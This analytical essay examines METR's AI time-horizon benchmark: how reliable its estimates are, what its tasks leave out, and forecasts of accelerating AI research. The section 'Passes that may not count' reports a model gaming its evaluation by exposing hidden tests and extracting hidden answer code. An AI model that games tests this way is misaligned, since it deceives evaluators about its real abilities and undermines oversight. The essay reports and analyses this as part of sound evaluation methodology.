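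METR's test suite has too few long tasks to measure Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR called measurements in this range unstable and gives no precise estimates above it.

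A rough calculation shows how much five tasks can matter. Rearranging the formula gives

$$h = t \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose we had to estimate the horizon from five tasks of 16 hours each, keeping the slope at 0.6. If the system passes two of them, the estimate is about 8 hours. If it passes three, the estimate is about 31 hours, so one task changes it almost fourfold. Running each task eight times gives much less information than running forty different tasks once, because repeated runs tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's runs on a task all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, whereas METR's type of model would predict about 60% if the runs were independent. METR's actual fit also uses the shorter tasks, which makes the estimate somewhat more stable, but the upper end of the interval for Mythos is still more than six times the lower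 end.

By "at least 16 hours", METR means that its best estimate had reached the end of the range where it trusts the suite. Readers could mistake the phrase for a statistical lower bound, but the interval extends down to 8.5 hours, and someone who needs a cautious minimum should use that figure. METR added that it could still use the suite to detect a system much more capable than the best publicly known ones, but not to measure the gap precisely. It therefore withheld the exact level and kept a rough comparison, which seems right given how few long tasks it had.

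The same problem had already affected Opus 4.6. Its estimate of 12 hours was twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. When Barry left out the tasks that METR has made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours 11 minutes. The difference came almost entirely from a few AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are probably genuine. If so, the drop shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite.

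METR had tried to prepare for this in January, when it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

Test data run out much sooner at higher reliability levels. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with well under 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no system could score above 98%, and the method would put every system's 99% horizon at zero. METR has 228 tasks in total, which is too few to support publishing a 99% horizon.

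### Passes that may not count

Counting passes is useful only if a pass shows the ability the task was meant to test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

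METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, and 270 hours is nine times the length of the longest task in the suite. METR said it didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

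A smaller example shows where the differences come from. Suppose a system attempts ten 16-hour tasks. It passes three and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other four. Its success rate is 30% if we count the cheating as failure, 50% if we leave it out and 70% if we count it as success. At a slope of 0.6, these rates give horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

Counting the attempts in which the system cheated as failures assumes it could have done none of those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes it could have done them all. Leaving them out assumes that those tasks were no harder for it than the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. For Sol, leaving them out also removed all the data on several informative long tasks.

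In the example, the honest success rate would have been between 30% and 70%. Sol's 11.3 hours is a similar floor only if METR caught all the cheating. METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so different wording could have produced a different horizon for the same system.

METR could still conclude that Sol was "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art" on software and research tasks, based on scores OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From the same evidence, it judged that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible and didn't reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

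This fallback forecast answers a coarser question than the time horizon does. Someone who wants to know whether a system can take over AI research doesn't need to know whether its horizon is 11 hours or 20. The other benchmark scores are useful because cheating that worked on METR's tasks wouldn't automatically raise them, although the model could have cheated there too. The trend is weaker evidence because it makes a large jump unlikely in advance but doesn't rule out that this system is the exception. OpenAI supplied the scores and had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. Together, the evidence suggests that the system is probably not far ahead of its rivals, which is less than METR would normally report but still useful.

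### What a tenfold gain means

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes the task harder for an AI system by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the results of 26 AI systems. In their main model, each task has a difficulty, $\theta$, which they estimate largely from which systems pass it, and each system has an ability, $\alpha$. For a given system and task, the log-odds of a pass are

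$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta\theta$$

A function $f$ converts the time a task takes humans into an average difficulty. The function can curve but cannot decrease, and individual tasks can be harder or easier than that average. In METR's formula, $f$ is effectively linear in the logarithm of human time.

The estimated $f$ is close to a straight line over most of the range, but it's nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

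Suppose, for example, that difficulty rises by 0.1 units with each doubling of human time inside the flat region and by 1 unit outside it. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes about 3.3 doublings, so if that range is flat, a system needs to improve by only 0.33 units. Above 30 minutes, where the region ends, the same improvement extends the horizon to only about 38 minutes. A fast rise in the horizon can therefore mean that systems are moving through tasks of nearly equal difficulty.

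The evidence for the bend is fairly good. Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on groups of tasks they had left out of the fit, and their model did better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For individual systems, most of the differences were too uncertain to separate from zero. For the strongest systems, the bent and straight versions give nearly the same results, so the correction doesn't change METR's recent estimates much.

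It is mainly useful as a check on new data. Nguyen and Fithian propose plotting each task's estimated difficulty against its human time to reveal flat stretches. They also plot each system's chance of passing tasks of several fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. The curves for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks almost merge, so human time is a poor guide to which of those tasks a system will pass. Nguyen and Fithian warn that nothing guarantees a straight line for tasks longer than those in the suite. If difficulty were also flat between two days and two weeks, for example, a small improvement could produce a huge jump in the horizon.

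Evaluators can report abilities without converting them into hours. After rescaling, the abilities in Nguyen and Fithian's model match METR's published horizons almost exactly, more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of relative ability even where its vertical axis, in human minutes, is doubtful. But Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, the way each degree on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat. Even if a system's horizon rose tenfold in human time, we couldn't say that the system became ten times more capable.

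In other kinds of work, the time a task takes humans may not predict AI success at all. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a low correlation between the two on video-understanding tasks. When the correlation is that low, the formula still yields an $h$, but the number has no useful meaning, and METR's method should not be used to give an estimate.

### Why the growth rate is more reliable than the level

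Estimates of how long tasks take humans add further error, which is large for long tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks in the suite are probably overestimated on average, because the highest values in a noisy set tend to be too high. That would make the estimated horizons of the strongest systems too high as well.

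Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect. If one engineer finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, accounts for the failed attempts, which raises horizons by 28–47%. Kwa says METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

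The table collects this and other changes to the analysis. All but the last row come from Barry.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error in METR's fitting procedure (March 2026) | Up to 20% lower for recent systems |
| Other reasonable success curves | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Private tasks only | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, within 5–10% for most others |
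| Treating tasks over 8 hours as 8 hours long | 10–15% lower for recent systems |
| Adjusting for noise in human times | Perhaps 25–40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

METR's intervals are wide enough to contain most of these changes, but Barry still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. METR reported a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Quoting such an estimate to the minute gives a false impression of precision.

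Growth is a different matter. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date,

$$\log_2 h = a + b \times \text{date}$$

and the doubling time is $1/b$. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor. Correcting the error raises $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged. Horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours become 2.3, 4.6, 9.2 and 18.4 hours, and each is still double the one before.

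ErnestScribbler's results fit this pattern. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That figure is hypothetical, not an estimate of the actual error, but the possibility of such an error can give a forecaster good reason to report the doubling time without reporting the horizons themselves.

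An error that grows with task length is more serious. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks, but the longest take half as long as METR estimates. Kwa notes that the suite's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so removing one makes the long-run doubling time about 8% longer. But if measured growth in the most recent year was from 1 hour to 8 hours, and the whole error falls within that range, real growth was from 1 hour to 4. That is two doublings instead of three, so the doubling time was six months instead of four. The long-run rate can therefore be reliable when a claim of recent acceleration isn't. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with this concern about 2025, which arises because most of the longer tasks have no human baselines.

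ErnestScribbler identifies another possible error of this kind, which nobody outside METR can test. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be shorter than the engineers who timed the easy ones would have needed, and the horizon would really be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this. Even a robust doubling time describes only the past. Jonas Moss reports in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that four reasonable models fit METR's data equally well but give very different forecasts.

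### How the tasks differ from real work

Changing the statistics can't fix a task suite that leaves out much of what people do at work. This omission is Nathan Witkin's main complaint in *Against the METR graph*, which calls the tasks contrived and unrealistic. He relies partly on METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. Every task has to be automatically scorable, which leaves less room for open-ended problems and value judgements. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few involve using a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR's human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers.

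The two criticisms affect different claims. If METR's engineers are consistently faster or slower than typical ones, the level of the horizon is wrong but its growth rate isn't. Kwa describes METR's engineers as skilled professionals and says top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He estimates that reasonable alternative conventions for human times have an effect of more than a factor of 1.25, which is small next to METR's intervals.

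The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem for applying the horizon outside the suite. Kwa reports that METR found horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks. If that ratio still held, a system with a 12-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 7 to 18 minutes on the visual tasks. He also writes that AI developers can train on any task that a program can score, so scores on such tasks tend to overstate performance in real work.

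Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows "almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He is right that a software horizon isn't enough for that forecast, but that is no reason to dismiss it as a measure of progress on the kind of software tasks METR uses. Even for those tasks, very long horizons are harder to interpret. Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. It could mean that a system can replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do the whole job alone. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so its data can't show which meaning is correct.

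### METR's new tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published results that address the shortage of long tasks and the lack of open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update adds tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It gives a doubling time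 of roughly 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, longer than any task in the old suite, so the new tasks let METR publish an estimate in a range where it had declined to give one in the spring. But the estimate depends more heavily on human completion times. If an estimated length can easily be wrong by a factor of four, as Barry found, a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 or 160. Barry's figure comes from tasks that people had completed, so applying it to week-long tasks is an extrapolation. METR covers difficulty estimates and the timing of human attempts in a separate appendix.

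A second appendix covers diagnostics for the time horizon, which are particularly important for new long tasks because of the possibility that Nguyen and Fithian raise. Before comparing a recent doubling with earlier ones, a reader needs to know whether difficulty still rises at the same rate with the time humans need for a task.

METR also included tasks that depend on judgement. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations, and METR staff scored them and considered none of them useful. In another, the systems rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America contrasts such tasks with coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, so developers can train their systems more easily.

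The evaluation-design task has the opposite problem from the one METR had with Mythos. If every system produces nothing useful, they all score zero on a count of useful evaluations, and METR can't tell from that count which is closest to succeeding. The success rate also never crosses 50%, so METR can't calculate a time horizon for this kind of work. It can report that none of the systems it tested designed an evaluation its staff would use. The working-week figure applies to tasks whose answers someone can check.

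## When a capability trend should not be carried forward

According to METR's November figures, the time horizon of AI systems doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anyone who extends that rate to next year's systems assumes that the process behind the growth will continue unchanged, that the fitted curve has the right shape, and that whatever they are forecasting increases with the time horizon.

Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If AI systems start to speed up the research that improves them, the growth process has changed. If a steady exponential and an accelerating curve fit the measurements equally well, the data don't show which shape is right. And if someone uses the time horizon to predict when AI will take over a company's research, the forecast is about something METR didn't measure. A changed process can make a forecast for next month wrong, whereas uncertainty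 about the shape adds little error over the first doubling or two. Measuring one thing and predicting another can make even a statement about today's systems wrong.

### The fitting window

The slope of METR's trend line depends on which models go into the fit. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024 and 131 days for those released since 2023. METR's older estimate for the whole period from 2019 was 207 days.

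METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppose we want to know when the horizon will reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. That would take $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | About 300 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | About 440 days |
| Since 2019 (older estimate) | 207 days | About 700 days |

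Counting from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos, the first row gives January 2027 and the last gives February 2028. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and using its two ends, the wait could be from about 140 to 890 days.

A short window picks up a real change sooner, but it contains few models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) notes that METR's original paper mentioned a possible speed-up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, but had only six data points to support it. The enlarged suite later confirmed faster growth. At the time, however, a run of lucky scores in six points would have looked the same, so the newest window isn't the best choice in general.

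### A check on held-out data

A forecaster can test a growth rate on past data without waiting for new models. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book by an engineer who builds trading systems, recommends this kind of test, which traders call walk-forward validation.

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 273 days later, in late November. At the 207-day rate, the horizon should by then have reached

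$$60 \times 2^{273/207} \approx 150 \text{ minutes}$$

METR measured 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval from 170 to 729. The forecast was less than half the measured value and just below the interval. Growth from 60 to 320 minutes in that time implies a doubling time of about 113 days.

This check is rough. It starts from one model rather than the fitted line, so an unusually low score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would make later growth look too fast. It also uses figures from before METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Lowering the Opus 4.5 interval by the full 20% would put it at about 136 to 583 minutes, which includes the forecast. The check is therefore fair evidence that the old rate was too slow in 2025, but the old rate comes close to passing.

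In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR said it was fairly confident of "around 1-4 doublings per year", a more cautious claim than its headline rate. Starting from 60 minutes, that range gives about 100 to 480 minutes for late November, which comfortably includes 320. The 89-day rate gives about 500 minutes, which is also inside the measured interval, but METR fitted that rate to data that included Opus 4.5, so the agreement doesn't test the rate.

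METR scored the same models on an enlarged suite of tasks and found a similar long-run doubling time. Saks argues that this supports the measurements but not the extension of the trend into the future. He also proposes widening a forecast's interval to allow for all the versions of the forecast that the forecaster could have tried. He predicted that this would widen the interval of one well-known AI forecast by a factor of at least 2.3, but the factor was only 1.285. This suggests that the correction for a forecaster's search among versions can be modest. It also does not account for a change in the growth process, which could easily matter more.

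### A change in the growth process

Some forecasters have expected growth to slow. *METR Time Horizons* attributed the fast doublings of 2024 and 2025 largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model trains by attempting tasks and receiving a score. Developers could scale it up quickly while it used little of their computing power, but not once it used a large share. The paper therefore forecast a return to seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027. METR's November rate shows no slowdown so far, although a rate fitted over a long window would be slow to reflect one.

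The strongest evidence suggests that progress at Anthropic has sped up. METR studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

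The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index, created by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimates that Anthropic's version has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). If it had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now rise by 19, and a forecast that extended the old trend from October 2025 would be 9 points too low after a year.

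The interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, reports that other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 estimate may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

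Outsiders couldn't have found the same result from released models alone. Anthropic's published estimate was 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. A trend in public models can therefore lag months behind a change inside a company.

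### Why the cause of the acceleration matters

METR is confident that growth in training compute did not speed up. It guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, then under this guess AI assistance accounts for 0.8 of the extra year and other causes for the other 0.2.

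A forecast for next year depends heavily on that split. Let $C$ be the capability index, $a$ its old growth rate and $s$ the factor by which AI assistance speeds up research. Then

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a \cdot s(C)$$

While $s$ stays close to 1, the index follows a straight line with slope $a$. If better models make $s$ larger, the slope rises with the index, and forecasters cannot estimate the new slope from the old line. Lucas described this problem for economic models. But if most of the acceleration came from a one-time improvement in training methods, growth could slow again.

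The evidence about the cause is weaker than the evidence about the rate. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about that because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

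Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much". It also notes that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, although METR takes no payment from AI companies.

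There are also substantive objections. OpenAI's own research, published in November, found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with competitors, which would also help explain why METR's estimate is lower when it includes all developers. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about the computing power used for training doesn't settle this, because companies also spend money on staff and experiments.

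METR lists the main ways its estimate could be wrong. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

The evidence is strong enough to stop using Anthropic's old growth rate as the central forecast for its index, but not to forecast 1.9 times that rate for several years, since the new rate comes from about a year of one company's models. It is hard to tell even where the models stand now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but called it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown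 calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

### When the data don't determine the curve

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares how well several curves fit four measures of progress, including the ECI and METR's time horizon. On three of the four, it finds strong evidence that progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight line would allow. The best fit uses two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and one for other models. The reasoning models show a one-time jump in performance and then growth two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves fit any one measure well, so Epoch doesn't give a precise growth rate.

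A one-time jump and a lasting increase in the growth rate lead to different forecasts, but a single fitted line shows both as a steeper slope. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, with readings every quarter for two years, and gains an extra 5 points once, halfway through. A line fitted to all eight readings rises by 13.8 points a year, although growth was 10 points a year both before and after the jump. If growth continues at that rate, a forecast that extends the line will overshoot by nearly 4 more points each year.

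The choice of success rate can also change the apparent shape of a trend. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that METR's 80% horizons sped up for a while, then returned to roughly their earlier slope from OpenAI's o3 onward. Claude Opus 4.6 looked like a leap on the 50% chart, but on the 80% chart it was close to a straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2. One reader suggested that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. The 80% figures have weaknesses too, since METR derives both horizons from the same two-parameter curve, so they give reason to doubt the leap but don't disprove it.

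Small differences in shape matter most for distant dates. Suppose that the next doubling takes four months and that each doubling takes $r$ times as long as the one before. The time needed for $n$ doublings is then

$$T_n = 4 \times \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r} \text{ months}$$

or simply $4n$ months if $r = 1$. Starting from 16 hours, seven doublings lead to about a working year and twelve to more than thirty working years.

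| $r$ | 3 doublings | 7 doublings | 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 months | 16 months | 19 months |
| 0.9 | 11 months | 21 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 28 months | 48 months |
| 1.1 | 13 months | 38 months | 86 months |

The four rows differ by about three months after three doublings and by more than five years after twelve. With $r = 0.8$, the formula reaches an infinite horizon at 20 months, which is a good reason not to extrapolate it that far. The first few doublings barely help in choosing a row, because noise as large as METR reports would hide a difference of about a month per doubling.

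The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a parameter of this kind in its forecasting model. Thomas Kwa of METR writes that changing it can move the model's date for the first "Automated Coder", an AI system that could take over an AI company's programming, from 2028 to 2050. He adds that there is little data on how strongly the time horizon will accelerate. A member of the project replied that the model also allows growth slower than exponential, so the date can move arbitrarily far into the future. If a parameter that the data barely constrain can move the date by 22 years, the date mainly reflects the forecaster's opinion about that parameter. That opinion may be well informed, but readers should know that it doesn't come from the trend.

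The choice of vertical scale is a further problem. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. That increase was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but it was only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than a dozen since the first models on METR's chart. If no scale of capability has units of constant size, as Gregory Lewis argues, the same measurements can show progress accelerating on one scale but not on another.

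This weakens the common practice of checking one capability measure against another. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the ECI, like the time horizon, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024, and takes the agreement as support. Lewis replies to such arguments that benchmark designers build their tests around current models, so both measures could share the same distortion. A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by predicting a definite event, such as a system passing a named set of tasks, because such a prediction doesn't depend on the scale.

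### When the forecast is about something else

Soon after METR published its first trend in 2025, people began using it to predict when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The commentary *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) objected that METR had measured the length of certain tasks, not the ability to replace most workers. It argued that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

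Changing the definition of the target can move a forecast date by decades. In a survey discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording a question about the same target can shift the answers by another ten to fifteen years. Forecasts made by several methods have all moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues regard that direction as robust but the dates as highly sensitive to definitions and methods. Their paper is a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked and revised.

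Naam tests the link between benchmarks and real work with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. He estimates that AI systems complete real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for failures caused by ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. For comparison, he converts ECI scores into METR's 80% horizons, using the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling. The converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's real tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

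Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A task METR lists at five hours might then count as half an hour at OpenAI. If the full factor of ten applied, the remaining gap would be a factor of about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google.

Horizons also exaggerate differences in success rates. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, a system with an 80% horizon of 33 × 16 minutes should succeed on about 97% of 16-minute tasks. Naam's estimate for OpenAI is 80%. So a 33-fold gap in horizon can correspond to a drop of 17 percentage points in success on tasks of the same length. That drop is still serious for anyone who has to fix the errors, because the system fails six or seven times as often.

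If the gap were constant, a forecaster could correct for it. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 15 months at METR's fast rate and nearly three years at its older one. Naam says the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. This is his most important claim, since it would mean that neither the level nor the rate of the benchmark trend carries over to real work. But four months is a short period, and even at METR's fast rate the horizon would grow by a factor of only about 2.6. Researchers may also have started giving better models harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

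Other evidence points to errors in the opposite direction. METR's study of Anthropic mentions signs that growth in the company's index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. On some very precisely specified software projects, AI agents have also done far better than their measured horizons would suggest. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives the examples of a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months to write, though she doesn't claim the results were perfect. Benchmarks can therefore overstate or understate how well AI does real work, depending on how clearly someone can specify the job.

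Cotra also doubts that task length keeps the same meaning for tasks longer than a few weeks. A team can usually split a month-long software project into parts, which is hard to do with a one-hour debugging task. Most long projects may therefore be bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some AI agents assigning work to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a project so cleanly is itself a long and difficult task. But extrapolating from 16 hours to 167 hours crosses the range where the measure may start to mean something different, and the existing data can't show what happens there.

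### The case against abstaining

Cautious forecasts of AI progress have often been too low, and someone who repeatedly declines to forecast may miss a change that a simple extrapolation would have predicted. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The best system then had a horizon of about 5 hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 by year's end. She set her median at 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In February, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take the number literally, but she noted that the system had solved at least once 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and she raised her year-end guess to more than 100 hours.

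Most of the difference comes from the fitting window. Starting from a time horizon of 5 hours in late November 2025, doubling every 207 days gives about 19 hours at the end of 2026, while doubling every 89 days gives about 115. METR published the faster rate two weeks after Cotra's first forecast.

The revision may turn out to be too high. News reports of METR's November results described a horizon of about a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and far below 100 hours, although METR obtained this result partly from new tasks. Her January median was clearly too low, but we can't yet say that the whole range was.

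Other careful forecasters have made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, has said recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. METR thought a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research usually has diminishing returns and progress had depended on growing computing power. Most of the project's staff changed their minds after seeing the internal data. Other forecasts err in the opposite direction, such as the *AI 2027* projection that Naam criticises, so we shouldn't just double every forecast.

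This record is a good argument against relying on an old, slow trend but a weaker one against declining to forecast, because most of the forecasts that were too low came from carrying forward a past rate that forecasters should have questioned. A forecaster who had declined in January to give a single growth rate for 2026 would not have been proved wrong by Opus 4.6.

The main danger of declining to forecast is that people take it to mean nothing will happen soon. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and wrote in February that she no longer saw "any solid trend we can extrapolate to say it won't happen soon". The slow trend had been a reason for reassurance, and once it no longer applies, that reassurance is unjustified, even without a new, earlier date. Someone who withholds a date because growth may have sped up should say so, or readers will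 assume the old date still stands.

### Which claims survive

A forecast about AI progress usually combines a direction, a rate over the next few months and a date for a distant milestone, and some of these can be wrong while others are right.

| What has failed | Direction | Rate over the next few months | Distant date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The growth process has changed | Usually survives an acceleration; less certain after a slowdown | Use only data from after the change, with a wide range | Withhold |
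| The data don't determine the curve | Survives | Survives for one or two doublings | Withhold, or give a separate date for each plausible curve |
| The forecast concerns something else | Survives if the two quantities have risen together so far | Survives for the benchmark only | Withhold until someone has measured the target itself |

The claim that AI is improving at checkable software tasks is about as secure as any in the field. Every fitting window shows growth, and so do all the plausible analyses of Anthropic's index. A forecaster can reasonably predict that the best systems will complete longer tasks of this kind by mid-2027 than they do now. METR's windows suggest that task length doubles every three to seven months, and the recent data are closer to the faster end. That range is wide, but METR's similar range from 2025 passed the held-out check that the single long-run rate narrowly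 failed.

All three problems apply to predicting when AI systems will be able to carry out month-long research projects without help. AI assistance may be changing the growth rate, the curve is uncertain beyond a few doublings, and success on research inside companies has so far been well below what benchmarks imply. Extrapolating from 16 hours with the 89-day doubling time to announce January 2027 would ignore these problems, and so would using the 207-day doubling time to promise that such systems won't arrive before 2028.

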